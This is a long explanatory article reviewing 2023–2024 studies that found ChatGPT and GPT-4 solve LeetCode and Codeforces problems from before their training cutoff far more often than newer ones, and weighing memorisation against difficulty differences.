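# Do language models solve older coding problems better than newer ones, and is that memorisation?

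## What is being compared when a model is tested on old and new coding problems?

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. These models also write computer code, and researchers often test how well they do it by giving them problems from programming websites and running the programs they produce. In 2023, several research groups sorted the problems by date and found that the models did far better on old ones than on recent ones. In the best-known comparison, *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023) found that about 68% of ChatGPT's programs for older problems were correct, compared with about 20% for newer ones.

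Models may score higher on older problems because the solutions were in their training data, in which case a good part of the score is recall. The newer problems could also be harder, and comparing the two scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

### How a solution reaches the training data

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) only outlines how the company built GPT-4, one of the two models at the centre of the 2023 studies. OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a document, using public data such as internet text and data licensed from other companies. It then adjusted the model with human feedback. During the prediction stage, the training procedure repeatedly compares the model's guess with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable, over an enormous number of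 repetitions. The procedure doesn't distinguish between learning a general rule and learning a particular passage, since both improve the predictions.

The same procedure works on code, which is also text. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), gives more detail about where the code comes from. To train a model called Codex, the researchers gathered Python files in May 2020 from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. After filtering, they had 159 gigabytes to train on.

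A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, there is little or nothing in its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* documentation gives a cutoff of 1 September 2021 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the version of ChatGPT that most of the early studies used. OpenAI says "the vast majority" of GPT-4's pre-training data ends in the same month, and adds in a footnote that the training data include a small amount of more recent material. The 2023 studies framed their question in terms of 2021 because the two models share this date.

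During a contest held in March 2019 on Codeforces, a site that runs programming competitions, the public can see only each problem's statement and a few example tests. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, think it highly unlikely that anyone could find similar content online before the contest closes. Afterwards, the site releases every competitor's program and the test cases it had kept secret (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*). The organisers typically post an editorial, which explains the intended solution. Some contestants also copy their programs to GitHub, where Chen and colleagues already knew of more than ten public repositories of Codeforces solutions in 2021. In 2020, a crawler (a program that downloads web pages in bulk) can therefore pick up the statement, several working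 programs and a written explanation of why they work. It may also pick up a solution without the statement, because people who post code often leave out the problem it solves.

A problem from a March 2022 contest goes through the same stages, but only after OpenAI had gathered nearly all of GPT-4's training data. That data would have included a lot about the techniques needed to solve the problem but, barring leaks, nothing about the problem itself.

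For GPT-4, the 2019 problem is pre-cutoff and the 2022 problem is post-cutoff. The labels depend on the model, so the 2022 problem is pre-cutoff for any model whose training data run to 2024.

The cutoff is not sharp. OpenAI says some later material got into the training data, and a problem from August 2021 counts as pre-cutoff even though people had only a few weeks to post copies of its solution. Both should make the measured difference between old and new problems smaller than it would be with a clean cutoff.

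### LeetCode and Codeforces

Most of the evidence comes from two websites. One is LeetCode, a large library of short problems on algorithms and data structures. *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (2025) describes it as a common tool for preparing for technical job interviews. LeetCode labels each problem easy, medium or hard. In *LeetCodeDataset* (2025), a collection of about 2,870 of these problems, 24% are easy, 52% medium and 24% hard. An easy problem needs only basic syntax and a simple data structure, while a hard one may require combining several algorithms or finding a mathematical insight. The site has lately added about 350 problems a year, many of them through weekly contests with public dates, so researchers can tell roughly when a problem appeared.

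Codeforces problems come from competitions and tend to embed the task in a story. In one that Huang and colleagues reproduce, a bored student in a lesson on harmonic analysis has to find four vectors in four-dimensional space, with every coordinate 1 or −1 and every pair at right angles, and then solve the same problem with four replaced by larger powers of two. The contestant has to work out the task from the story, find a construction that works at every size, and write a program that prints the answer within time and memory limits.

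Instead of three labels, Codeforces gives each problem a number from 800 to 3500, in steps of 100. The number is on the same scale as the ratings of the contestants. The site's founder, who posts there as MikeMirzayanov, explained that a contestant has about a 50% chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own, 75% if the problem is 200 points lower and 90% if it is 400 points lower. These figures fit the Elo formula, familiar from chess, in which the chance of success is

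1 / (1 + 10^((problem rating − contestant rating) / 400)).

The ratings are based on how people did during the contest itself, so they are more informative than three labels, but they are still estimates. In 2020 MikeMirzayanov changed the formulas after users complained of odd values, and recalculated the ratings of the whole archive. He said he did not think the new ratings were perfect either.

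### Verdicts, accepted rate and pass@1

Both sites are online judges. A user submits a program, and the site runs it on test cases the user does not have and returns a verdict. The LeetCode problem Two Sum, which Liu and colleagues use to illustrate their prompts, shows how the verdicts differ. The input is a list of numbers and a target, and the program must return the positions of the two numbers that add up to the target. For the list 4, 9, 2, 6 and the target 10, the answer is positions 0 and 3, counting from zero.

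- *Accepted*: the program passes every test.
- *Wrong Answer*: it runs but gets a test wrong, for instance because it returns the numbers 4 and 6 instead of their positions.
- *Compile Error*: the judge cannot turn the code into a runnable program, perhaps because it uses a variable that the programmer never declared.
- *Runtime Error*: the program crashes on some test, say by reading past the end of the list.
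- *Time Limit Exceeded*: it is too slow. A program that tries every possible pair is correct, but on a long enough list it will run out of time.

A program must pass every test to count as correct, so one that passes 99 out of 100 fails, just like one that passes none. Because some Codeforces problems have more than 500 tests and pass-or-fail scoring loses that detail, Roberts and colleagues also look at the share of tests passed.

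The accepted rate is the share of submitted programs that the judge accepts. If a model writes one program for each of 200 problems and 120 get through, the rate is 60%. In its own tests of GPT-4, OpenAI reported 31 of 41 easy LeetCode problems solved, 21 of 80 medium and 3 of 45 hard, or about 76%, 26% and 7%. (LeetCode also shows its users an "acceptance rate", as LeetCode's *Start your Coding Practice* mentions, but that is a statistic about one person's submissions and has nothing to do with these studies.)

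The other common score is pass@1, the probability that a single program from the model passes all the tests. It needs a definition of its own because models usually choose their words with some randomness, and the same prompt can give a correct program on one occasion and a faulty one on the next. Chen and colleagues define a general version, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs is correct. To estimate it they generate n programs for a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

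1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. The fraction is the chance that all k picks are failures. They then average over problems. With k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n.

Suppose a model writes five programs for each of three problems, and 5, 2 and 0 of them are correct. Then pass@1 is the average of 1, 0.4 and 0, or about 47%. With k = 5, the second problem counts as solved, so pass@5 is 67%. The choice of k can matter a great deal. Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems with one program each and 70.2% with a hundred. With one program per problem, as in the work of Roberts and colleagues, pass@1 and the accepted rate are equal.

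A fall in either score can be measured in percentage points or as a share of the old score. If a model solves 60% of old problems and 30% of new ones, its score has fallen by 30 percentage points, or by half. The post-cutoff drop is the fall in percentage points. This measure can mislead when the starting score is low. A model that solves 10% of the old hard problems and none of the new ones has dropped by only 10 points, but that is the largest drop possible from 10%.

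### Contamination, memorisation and generalisation

Contamination means that the training data contains test problems, their solutions, or close variants of either. Memorisation means that the model solves a problem by reproducing a stored solution, exactly or with small changes. Generalisation means that it solves a problem whose solution was not in the data by applying what it learned from other problems. Liu and colleagues worry that contamination can make writing code more like looking it up in a database.

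A model that saw a problem in training may solve it by recall, but it may also work out the solution. Two Sum, which asks for the positions of two numbers in a list that add up to a target, shows why the two are hard to tell apart. The standard fast solution goes through the list once. For each number, it calculates the partner needed to reach the target and checks a lookup table for it. If the partner isn't there, it stores the current number and its position in the table. This takes about half a dozen lines of Python. The web is full of copies, and GPT-4's training data almost certainly included some. The web also has many other programs that use lookup tables in this way. A model that produces the standard solution may therefore have reproduced a copy, or it may have applied a very common technique to a very simple task, as a competent programmer new to the problem would. Because both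 can produce the same program, even a close match with a published solution does not prove recall on a problem this short.

A model may also be unable to reproduce a solution that was in its training data. If the solution appeared only once among billions of other documents, the model may not have learned it well enough to reproduce it.

### The cutoff as a natural experiment

The best way to isolate the effect of having seen the old problems would be to train the same model twice, with and without them in its data, and compare how the two versions do on those problems. Only OpenAI could do that for GPT-4. Outsiders cannot even search the training data for the problems, because OpenAI has not released it.

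Roberts and colleagues proposed using the training cutoff as a natural experiment instead. In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control exposes some cases but not others, and the researchers compare the two groups afterwards. Here the event is OpenAI's decision to stop collecting data in September 2021, which presumably had nothing to do with what was on Codeforces that month. The training data probably includes problems from before the cutoff but not those from after it. The model, prompt and judge are the same for both groups.

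Comparing scores on old and new problems is an imperfect substitute for the real experiment because the problems are different. Suppose a model scores 60% on old problems and 30% on new ones, and an otherwise identical model trained without the old problems would have scored 40% on them. Then exposure accounts for 20 of the 30 points, and the other 10 arise because the new problems are harder for the model. If the second model would have scored 30% on the old problems, exposure accounts for the whole drop, and if it would have scored 60%, exposure accounts for none of it. Nobody observes the second model, so crediting the whole drop to exposure requires assuming that old and new problems are otherwise alike.

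The old and new problems should be alike in difficulty, because the mix of difficulties alone can change a score considerably. At the rates OpenAI reported for GPT-4, a test with a quarter easy, half medium and a quarter hard problems would give a score of about 34%. A test with half easy, a quarter medium and a quarter hard problems would give about 46%, a difference of 12 points with no change in the model. Researchers can deal with this by matching the two sets on difficulty, or by comparing old and new problems separately at each difficulty level.

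Other differences between old and new problems are harder to match. Roberts and colleagues found that the inputs in the Codeforces test cases were longer after the cutoff. The median rose from 18 characters to 38 for the public tests and from 21 to 27 for the hidden ones. It is unclear whether longer inputs make the problems harder for a model, and Roberts and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out an unmeasured factor linked to both a problem's date and the model's score. Matching by difficulty label works only if a "medium" problem from 2022 is about as hard as a "medium" problem from 2018.

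## How large was the drop in the best-known LeetCode study?

Liu and colleagues compared old and new problems as part of a broader study of ChatGPT's code, which also covered the code's complexity and security. They first posted the work in 2023, and *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* published it in June 2024.

### How the comparison worked

Liu and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They collected all the algorithm problems on LeetCode, going back to 2014, and split them at 1 January 2022 into 1,624 older problems and 354 newer ones. They used all the newer problems and a random sample of 374 older ones. Both groups had the same mix of difficulties, with about one easy and one hard problem for every two medium ones.

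The study labels its two groups "before 2021" and "after 2021", but the older group includes problems from 2021 itself, some of which appeared after GPT-3.5's training cutoff of 1 September 2021. At LeetCode's rate of about 350 new problems a year, perhaps 100 of the 1,624 older problems came out too late for the model to have seen. If ChatGPT did as badly on those as on the newer problems, leaving them out would raise its score on the older group, and therefore the size of the drop, by about three percentage points.

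For each problem, Liu and colleagues wrote five prompts, one each for C, C++, Java, Python and JavaScript. Each prompt contained the problem description, some example inputs and outputs, LeetCode's template with the required function name, and an instruction to write the solution in the given language. They used a separate conversation for each problem so that earlier problems could not affect ChatGPT's answers. Because OpenAI limited the number of queries, they gave ChatGPT one attempt at each of the 1,870 prompts for older problems and the 1,770 prompts for newer ones.

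Liu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to 0.7. At that setting, the model often chooses a token other than the most probable one. They then submitted the programs to LeetCode and recorded the verdicts.

### The accepted rates

ChatGPT did worse on the newer problems at every level of difficulty.

| Difficulty | Older problems | Newer problems | Drop in percentage points | Share of older score lost |
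|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89.80% | 52.47% | 37.33 | 42% |
| Medium | 70.95% | 13.90% | 57.05 | 80% |
| Hard | 40.13% | 0.66% | 39.47 | 98% |

ChatGPT's score fell by the most points on the medium problems, but it lost almost its entire score on the hard ones. Only three of its 454 programs for the hard problems were accepted (0.66%), two in Python and one in JavaScript. On the easy problems it still succeeded about half the time.

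The headline figures are averages over the five languages.

| Language | Older problems | Newer problems | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 47.24% | 15.38% | 31.86 |
| C++ | 68.63% | 19.37% | 49.26 |
| Java | 76.37% | 20.17% | 56.20 |
| Python | 75.35% | 23.93% | 51.42 |
| JavaScript | 74.44% | 22.51% | 51.93 |
| Average | 68.41% | 20.27% | 48.14 |

Across the five languages, ChatGPT's rate averages 68.41% on older problems and 20.27% on newer ones. Liu and colleagues write that the older rate exceeds the newer one "by 48.14%", but this is a difference in percentage points. As a share of the older rate, the drop is about 70%. C has the smallest drop in points mainly because ChatGPT was already worse at it on the older problems. In every language, the newer rate is between two thirds and three quarters lower than the older one.

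Two details of the calculation could have inflated the gap, but neither changes it much. First, the mix of difficulty differed slightly between the two groups. Weighting the rates for hard, medium and easy problems exactly 1:2:1 gives 68.0% for older problems and 20.2% for newer ones, so the drop is almost the same. Second, Liu and colleagues left out responses that were empty or irrelevant. Their percentages imply that they counted 1,245 accepted programs out of 1,820 for older problems and 356 out of 1,756 for newer ones, which means that 64 responses are missing, 50 of them for older problems. If all 64 count as failures, the rates become 66.6% and 20.1%, and the drop is still more than 46 points.

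ChatGPT was also less consistent across programming languages on the newer problems. When it solved an older medium problem in at least one language, it typically solved it in at least three quarters of the languages. When it solved a newer medium problem in at least one language, it typically solved it in half of them or fewer.

### What the significance test adds

Liu and colleagues report that the difference between the periods is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.008 and an effect size of 1. The test used only ten numbers, the five older and five newer rates in the table above, rather than individual results from the more than 3,500 programs.

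The test, called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, ranks the ten rates, ignoring the distances between them, and calculates how often a random division into two groups of five would be at least as lopsided as the real one. The lowest older rate (47.24%, for C) is above the highest newer rate (23.93%, for Python), so the older rates take the top five places. There are 252 ways to choose which five rates go in the older group. Only two are that lopsided, the real one and its mirror image, so the probability is 2/252, or about 0.008.

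Any ten rates would give the same p-value if the older and newer groups didn't overlap. If ChatGPT had scored between 24% and 28% on the older problems in all five languages, p would still be 0.008. The effect size, Cliff's delta, has the same limitation. It is the share of older-newer pairs in which the older rate is higher, minus the share in which the newer rate is higher. The older rate is higher in all 25 pairs, so the result is 1, however small the margins.

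The same test gives an odd result elsewhere in the paper. ChatGPT solved 90% of the older easy problems and 71% of the older medium ones, a gap of 19 points based on more than 1,300 programs. Yet the p-value, corrected for multiple comparisons, is 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. This is because ChatGPT's success rate on easy problems in C is slightly lower than its rates on medium problems in Java, Python and JavaScript.

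The results for the five languages also aren't independent, because they come from the same problems. If ChatGPT misunderstands a problem, it will probably fail in several languages. A more cautious calculation counts each problem once, as if its five programs always passed or failed together. Even then, with 374 older and 354 newer problems, the standard error of the drop is only about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 42 to 54 points. The drop is therefore far too large to be explained by chance in which problems were sampled, but the p-value of 0.008 is a poor way to show this.

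### How the programs failed

Wrong answers account for about 41 points of the 48-point drop. They rose from 17% of verdicts on older problems to 58% on newer ones. Programs that ran out of time rose from 2% to 6%. Compile and runtime errors together rose from 13% to 16%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.328).

On newer problems, ChatGPT was therefore almost as good at writing code that runs as it was on older ones, but the code often did the wrong thing. In one easy newer problem, the program has to use a box's length, width, height and mass to report whether the box is bulky, heavy, both or neither. ChatGPT's C program stored either "Bulky" or "Heavy", and then checked whether the stored word was equal to both at once. This is impossible, so the program returned "Bulky" for a box that was both.

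In both periods, the programs with wrong answers passed only about a quarter of the test cases on average, so they were usually not near misses. The true figure could be higher, because LeetCode stops testing at the first failure.

This pattern makes a superficial cause unlikely, such as ChatGPT producing more broken code for the newer prompts. The pattern is consistent with ChatGPT no longer being able to rely on remembered solutions, but also with the newer problems being harder to understand.

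Liu and colleagues looked up how often people's submissions to each problem pass. This is a rough measure of difficulty, since the rate also depends on who attempts the problem. Among the newer problems, the average pass rate was 66% for those ChatGPT solved and 48% for those it failed. Among the older problems, the rates were 55% and 47%. Combining these figures gives an average of a little over 50% in both periods, so by this measure people found the newer and older problems about equally hard.

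In the same figures, ChatGPT's successes followed human success more closely on the newer problems, with a gap of 18 points, than on the older ones, with a gap of 8. Recall could produce this pattern, because a remembered solution helps as much with a problem people find hard as with one they find easy. But the averages alone can't rule out other causes.

### Checks for disguised repeats and copied solutions

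If some of the newer problems were old problems reworded, ChatGPT could have solved them from memory, and its score on newer problems would overstate its ability on unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues used the "similar questions" listed on LeetCode's problem pages to find 142 pairs of an older and a newer problem. Two graduate students examined the pairs independently, then discussed them, and found no newer problem that was an easy reformulation of an older one. Some pairs had similar settings but completely different goals, and others had different settings but needed similar algorithms.

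The check is useful, but it covers only the pairs that LeetCode lists, and a newer problem could closely resemble one on another website. It also doesn't show whether the newer problems are harder.

To check for copying, Liu and colleagues then sampled 25 problems from each period, with five programs for each problem, and compared every program with five published solutions. None of ChatGPT's programs matched a published solution token for token. Six programs, all for older problems of easy or medium difficulty, were Type-2 clones, meaning they differed from a published solution only in details such as variable names. Liu and colleagues mention no such clones among the newer problems.

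Six out of 125 is 4.8%, although the paper reports more than 5%. Liu and colleagues call their result a lower bound because nobody could check every solution on the web, and a popular LeetCode problem has far more than five solutions there. But as with Two Sum, a near-copy of a short solution doesn't prove recall.

The lack of clones among the newer problems is also less informative than it looks. At the study's overall accepted rates, the sample would contain about 85 correct programs for older problems and about 25 for newer ones. If 6 in 85 correct programs resembled a published solution by coincidence, one would expect about two among the 25, and finding none would not be surprising.

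Liu and colleagues found that some compile errors occurred because ChatGPT used a function name that matched an older problem instead of the one it was given. The prompt for problem 2449, from the newer group, gave the required name, makeSimilar, but ChatGPT called its function minOperations, the name required by problem 1658, an older problem with a similar title. In another of the few cases like this, ChatGPT answered a newer problem about sorting even and odd positions with the function name from an older problem about sorting even and odd numbers. These errors suggest that the model had learned details of particular LeetCode problems, although minOperations is a natural enough name that it could have come from elsewhere.

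### Repeated attempts and repairs

The main study gave ChatGPT only one attempt per prompt, so luck may have affected its results. To check, Liu and colleagues picked nine problems at random from each period and had ChatGPT attempt each one ten times in each language, producing 450 programs per period. At temperature 0.7, the average accepted rate was 69.3% for the older problems and 18.7% for the newer ones, both within two percentage points of the main study's rates.

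The researchers repeated the experiment at temperature 0, where all ten attempts at a problem in a given language received the same verdict. ChatGPT solved 31 of the 45 combinations of problem and language (69%) in the older group and 7 of 45 (16%) in the newer group. The randomness setting therefore does not explain the drop.

The repeated attempts at temperature 0.7 also separate problems that ChatGPT could never solve from those it solved only occasionally. It succeeded on all ten attempts in 21 of the 45 combinations for the older problems, while its best result for the newer problems was nine out of ten. But it solved eight of the nine older problems and six of the nine newer ones at least once in at least one language. A good part of the drop in this small sample was therefore in reliability, since ChatGPT could find a correct program for most of the newer problems but usually failed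 on any single attempt.

The only older problem the model never solved was number 2122. LeetCode numbers its problems roughly in order of publication, and Liu and colleagues classed number 2124 as newer, so 2122 almost certainly appeared in the last weeks of 2021, after the training cutoff. Excluding it raises the rate for older problems at temperature 0.7 from 69% to 78%. The problem may just be difficult, but it shows how the late dividing date can lower the score on older problems.

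Liu and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT could fix its mistakes. They gave it the problem, its faulty program and LeetCode's error message, which for a wrong answer includes the failing test and the expected output. For the box problem, the message showed that the program had returned "Bulky" instead of "Both". ChatGPT had up to five rounds to produce a program that LeetCode accepted.

In the main repair experiment, ChatGPT fixed only 25 of 157 programs with wrong answers, and 16 of those 25 were for easy problems. Liu and colleagues do not divide these results by period, but they give results for individual problems in a smaller experiment. There, ChatGPT tried five separate times at each temperature to repair each of 20 faulty programs. At a temperature of 0.7, it succeeded in 58% of its attempts on older problems and 38% on newer ones. At a temperature of 0, the success rates were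 57% and 28%.

As in the main study, ChatGPT did worse on newer problems, even with the judge's feedback. These numbers are very uncertain, because the 40 programs come from only 13 problems and ChatGPT either succeeded every time or failed every time on most of the programs. Replacing one or two problems could change the averages a great deal.

### How the press reported it

Liu and colleagues write that ChatGPT "may have limitations" with problems it did not see in training, but they acknowledge that they don't know what the training data contained. PCMag's *ChatGPT Writes Decent Computer Code, When It Sticks to the Basics* (2024) quotes Tang, who called frequent exposure to the older problems "a reasonable hypothesis" for the better results.

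Some press coverage in July 2024 was less careful. According to IEEE Spectrum's *How Good Is ChatGPT at Coding, Really?*, ChatGPT "can only address problems it has previously encountered". The study's results contradict this. ChatGPT solved more than half of the easy problems that LeetCode published after 1 January 2022, at least four months after the training cutoff. The students' check found no sign that these were reworked versions of older problems. A short news item in *From ChatGPT to Gemini* described the success rate as seeming to "fall off a cliff", which is fair for the medium and hard problems but less so for the easy ones.

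PCMag also printed a wrong number. It gave ChatGPT's success rates on newer easy, medium and hard problems as 52%, 40% and 0.66%, but the rate for medium problems was 13.90%. The 40% may be a slip, since it is also the rate for older hard problems. The error makes the largest drop in the study, on medium problems, look like 31 points instead of 57.

The technology forum Slashdot carried long extracts from the magazine's report under the title *How Good Is ChatGPT at Coding, Really?*, and its readers drew different lessons. One concluded from the dates that ChatGPT was good at finding existing answers and poor at creating new ones. Another dismissed the whole study because nobody serious about coding would still use GPT-3.5, and a third was already working with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The model's age doesn't affect the comparison between old and new problems, since the same model attempted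 both, but it does limit how far the 68% and 20% apply to other models. Liu and colleagues say that their results hold only for the version they tested.

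## Did other studies of the same models find the same drop?

Other tests found the same drop, the first within days of GPT-4's release in March 2023. Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, gave GPT-4 twenty problems from the easy category on Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) reported his result in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* and then tested GPT-4 on problems from different times in 2021. It regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September, but none from after 12 September.

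Luck is not a plausible explanation for all ten successes being on old problems. If dates made no difference and the successes fell at random among the twenty problems, that would happen about once in 185,000 tries. But the sample is too small to measure the size of the drop, because a model that could solve a quarter of recent easy problems would still fail ten in a row about one time in eighteen. Narayanan and Kapoor give no counts for their follow-up, so it is hard to know how sharp the boundary in September was.

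For its technical report, OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on ten recent Codeforces contests of roughly six problems each, with ten attempts per problem. GPT-4 solved nothing in about half of the simulated contests. Its best result in any single contest corresponded to a rating of around 1300, while the easiest problems on Codeforces are rated 800. OpenAI published no matching figure for old contests, so its test supports He's low score on new problems but can't confirm the drop.

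### Codeforces on a larger scale

Huang and colleagues ran a larger version of He's test. They collected 4,957 Codeforces problems, grouped them into three bands by contest rating, and compared GPT-4's scores on problems from before and after September 2021. Its score fell from 81.42% to 11.73% in the easiest band, from 43.72% to zero in the middle band, and from 11.41% to zero in the hardest.

A model with the two scores from the easiest band would solve ten old problems out of ten about one time in eight, and fail ten new ones out of ten more than one time in four. A drop of about 70 points could therefore plausibly produce He's "10 and 0", if his easy problems were like those in that band.

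Comparing average scores before and after 2021 can't distinguish a sudden drop from a slow decline, because either would lower the later average. Huang and colleagues therefore used a sliding window. They scored GPT-4 on the problems from one stretch of time, then moved the stretch forward and scored it again, repeating this through the archive. The score fell steeply near September 2021, in every band and for every type of problem. This is stronger evidence than the two averages because the method doesn't use the cutoff date. The sliding window does make the date of the drop somewhat less precise, since stretches that straddle the cutoff include problems from both before and after it.

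GPT-4's programs also failed differently on problems from after the cutoff, more often getting the first test case wrong. On Codeforces, that test is usually the example printed in the problem statement, so the model had usually been shown the answer it got wrong. A program based on a half-remembered solution, or on the right idea with a special case overlooked, would tend to pass the example and fail a later test, so failing the example suggests that the program was solving a different problem. ChatGPT's wrong programs on LeetCode were also rarely close to correct, but this was equally true of old and new problems.

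Huang and colleagues tried several ways to rescue the score on new problems:

- They let GPT-4 write several programs for a problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. Extra attempts can only raise such a score, but they did not remove the fall.
- They used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before the code.
- They simplified the problem descriptions, in case the stories were getting in the way.
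- They tried fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task.

None of the last three helped consistently. The simplification result is the most informative, because it is evidence against the idea that GPT-4 knew how to solve the new problems and was only confused by the wording.

Scores fell less for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder than for GPT-4, but both models were much weaker than GPT-4 on the older problems, so their scores had less room to fall. The smaller falls therefore don't show that the two models generalised better.

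The zeros in the upper two bands are for GPT-4 in 2023, and later systems have done far better on new contest problems. Willison (2025) reports that an OpenAI system solved all twelve new problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September 2025.

### ChatGPT on LeetCode, three more times

Three other groups tested GPT-3.5 on LeetCode, where Liu, Tang and colleagues had found a drop of 48 points.

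*Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code* (Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 2,033 problems, nearly all that the site offered without a subscription. Of these, 501 were easy, 1,064 medium and 468 hard. ChatGPT wrote one Python program and one Java program for each problem, at temperature 0. Over all dates, it solved 66% of the problems in Python and 69% in Java.

When Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues split the problems into five periods, they found that ChatGPT solved more than half of the hard problems from before June 2021 but only about a tenth of those from later periods. Its pass rate fell much less on easy problems. In the worst case, the pass rate for problems from after January 2022 was a fifth of its earlier level.

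They also compared the dates of problems ChatGPT passed with the dates of those it failed, and reported a Cliff's delta of 0.51 for Python and 0.45 for Java, where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap. Unlike the effect size of 1 in the Liu and Tang study, these figures come from individual problems, so they give some indication of how strongly date and success are related.

The drop on hard problems starts in a period that begins in June 2021, three months before GPT-3.5's cutoff. That period probably extends past the cutoff, and few solutions to that summer's problems were online by the cutoff.

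Tian, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT the Ultimate Programming Assistant*, used a smaller, more careful sample of 120 problems from 2016 to 2020 and 120 from 2022. They left out 2021 because it mixes problems that may have been in the model's training data with ones that can't have been. Within each period they drew ten problems for every combination of three difficulty levels and four topics: arrays, strings, hash tables (the lookup tables of the Two Sum solution) and sorting. A change in the mix of topics or difficulty labels therefore can't explain the drop they found. GPT-3.5 made five attempts at each problem, in Python.

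ChatGPT's average success rate fell from 73% on the older problems to 26% on the newer ones, a drop of 47 points. It solved 105 of the 120 older problems at least once in five attempts, but only 45 of the 120 newer ones, a drop of 50 points. Allowing five attempts therefore did not shrink the overall drop, but the effect differed by difficulty. On easy problems the drop shrank from 37 points to about 18, because ChatGPT usually solved a new easy problem within five tries. On medium problems it grew from 62 points to about 73, because five attempts raised the older score almost to 100% and the newer score only a little.

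Tian and colleagues gave the same problems to two older models. Codex solved 61 of the 120 older problems at least once and 14 of the newer ones. CodeGen, an open model from outside OpenAI, solved 12 of the older problems and 3 of the newer ones. Both scores were about three quarters lower on the newer problems. ChatGPT's score fell by a little over half, and it did better than both older models on each set.

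*Unmasking the giant* (Arefin, Heya and colleagues, 2023) samples the most topics. Its 723 problems cover eleven areas, from dynamic programming (building up an answer from the answers to smaller cases) to binary search trees. The researchers pasted each problem into ChatGPT by hand, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4. The paper's percentages imply that 469 of the problems date from before September 2021 and 254 from after. The counts for all topics, added together, show that GPT-3.5 solved 53% of the older problems and 13% of the newer ones.

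Three of the four LeetCode studies give GPT-3.5's rates at each level of difficulty, and the rates for newer problems are especially close.

| Difficulty | Liu, Tang and colleagues | Tian and colleagues | Arefin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% → 52% | 95% → 58% | 85% → 41% |
| Medium | 71% → 14% | 80% → 18% | 60% → 14% |
| Hard | 40% → 1% | 43% → 1% | 29% → 2% |

This table may also explain why tests that ignored dates gave such different results for the same model. *Performance of Large Language Models in a Computer Science Degree Program* (2023) lists two results for GPT-3.5 on hard LeetCode problems. It solved none in OpenAI's test and 10 of 21 in another group's. We would expect this gap if OpenAI had used recent problems and the other group old ones, though other differences between the tests could also have produced it.

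All four studies found the drop, so one group's prompts or one unlucky sample can't reasonably explain it. But all four tested versions of GPT-3.5 on problems from LeetCode, which had only about 2,600 problems in March 2023, so the larger samples must overlap heavily. If LeetCode's problems became harder around the end of 2021, all four studies would show a drop, and their agreement would not be evidence of memorisation.

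For each problem, Arefin and colleagues recorded the share of human submissions that passed. Averaged over their topics, this share was about 51% for the older problems and 45% for the newer ones. By this rough measure, people also did worse on the newer problems, but by about 6 points, compared with 40 for GPT-3.5.

In a second experiment, they removed the worked examples and the constraints (the limits on the size and range of the input) from 673 problems, leaving only the main text. Both models did about as well as before on the older problems, but solved between 10% and 19% of the newer ones. GPT-4 had solved 26% of the newer problems with the full text, so its score fell by at least 7 percentage points.

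The models plausibly recognised the older problems and did not need the missing parts, but the experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The main text of a LeetCode problem usually contains the whole task, and the older problems may be easier to understand without examples. Arefin and colleagues think the results reflect some memorisation and some skill at filling gaps, since the models also solved new problems with parts missing and could not have remembered those.

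### Weaker models and the most popular problems

The largest overall fall on LeetCode, relative to the starting score, comes from a study of other models. *A Performance Study of LLM-Generated Code on Leetcode* (Coignion, Quinton and Rouvoy, 2024) mainly examined how fast the generated programs run, but it also compared results on 300 older problems with results on 204 from 2023 to check whether LeetCode was a fair test. Eight of the study's 18 models attempted both sets. These were the commercial coding assistant GitHub Copilot and seven small open models, including three versions of CodeGen. Their scores on the new set were about a tenth of those on the old one.

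Much of that tenfold fall probably arises because Coignion and colleagues took their older problems from those that LeetCode's users like most. People copy popular problems far more than obscure ones. The team searched public GitHub repositories for the text of one popular problem, 3Sum, and found about 4,000 matches. A model trained on that many copies could easily have memorised the problem, and few other LeetCode problems can be nearly as common. The study therefore compares new problems with the most widely copied old ones, while Liu, Tang and colleagues used typical old problems.

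A third of the old problems were labelled hard, compared with 22% of the new ones, so judging by the labels alone, the new set should have been easier. Coignion and colleagues acknowledge that the new problems may be harder in some way the labels miss, but say this is difficult to quantify.

The low scores also make the ratio look dramatic, because a modest loss of ability can remove nearly all of a weak model's score. On the new set, Copilot had a pass@1 of 9.2%, and none of the other seven models reached 5%. The result still shows that the drop is not limited to OpenAI's chatbots. LiveCodeBench, a later benchmark built from dated problems, found signs of contamination in a much wider range of models.

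### GPT-4 on new LeetCode problems

GPT-4's results on LeetCode look quite different from its results on Codeforces. The figures from Arefin and colleagues work out as follows.

| Difficulty | Older problems | Newer problems | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | 66% | 23 |
| Medium | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| Hard | 47% | 7% | 41 |
| All | 65% | 26% | 39 |

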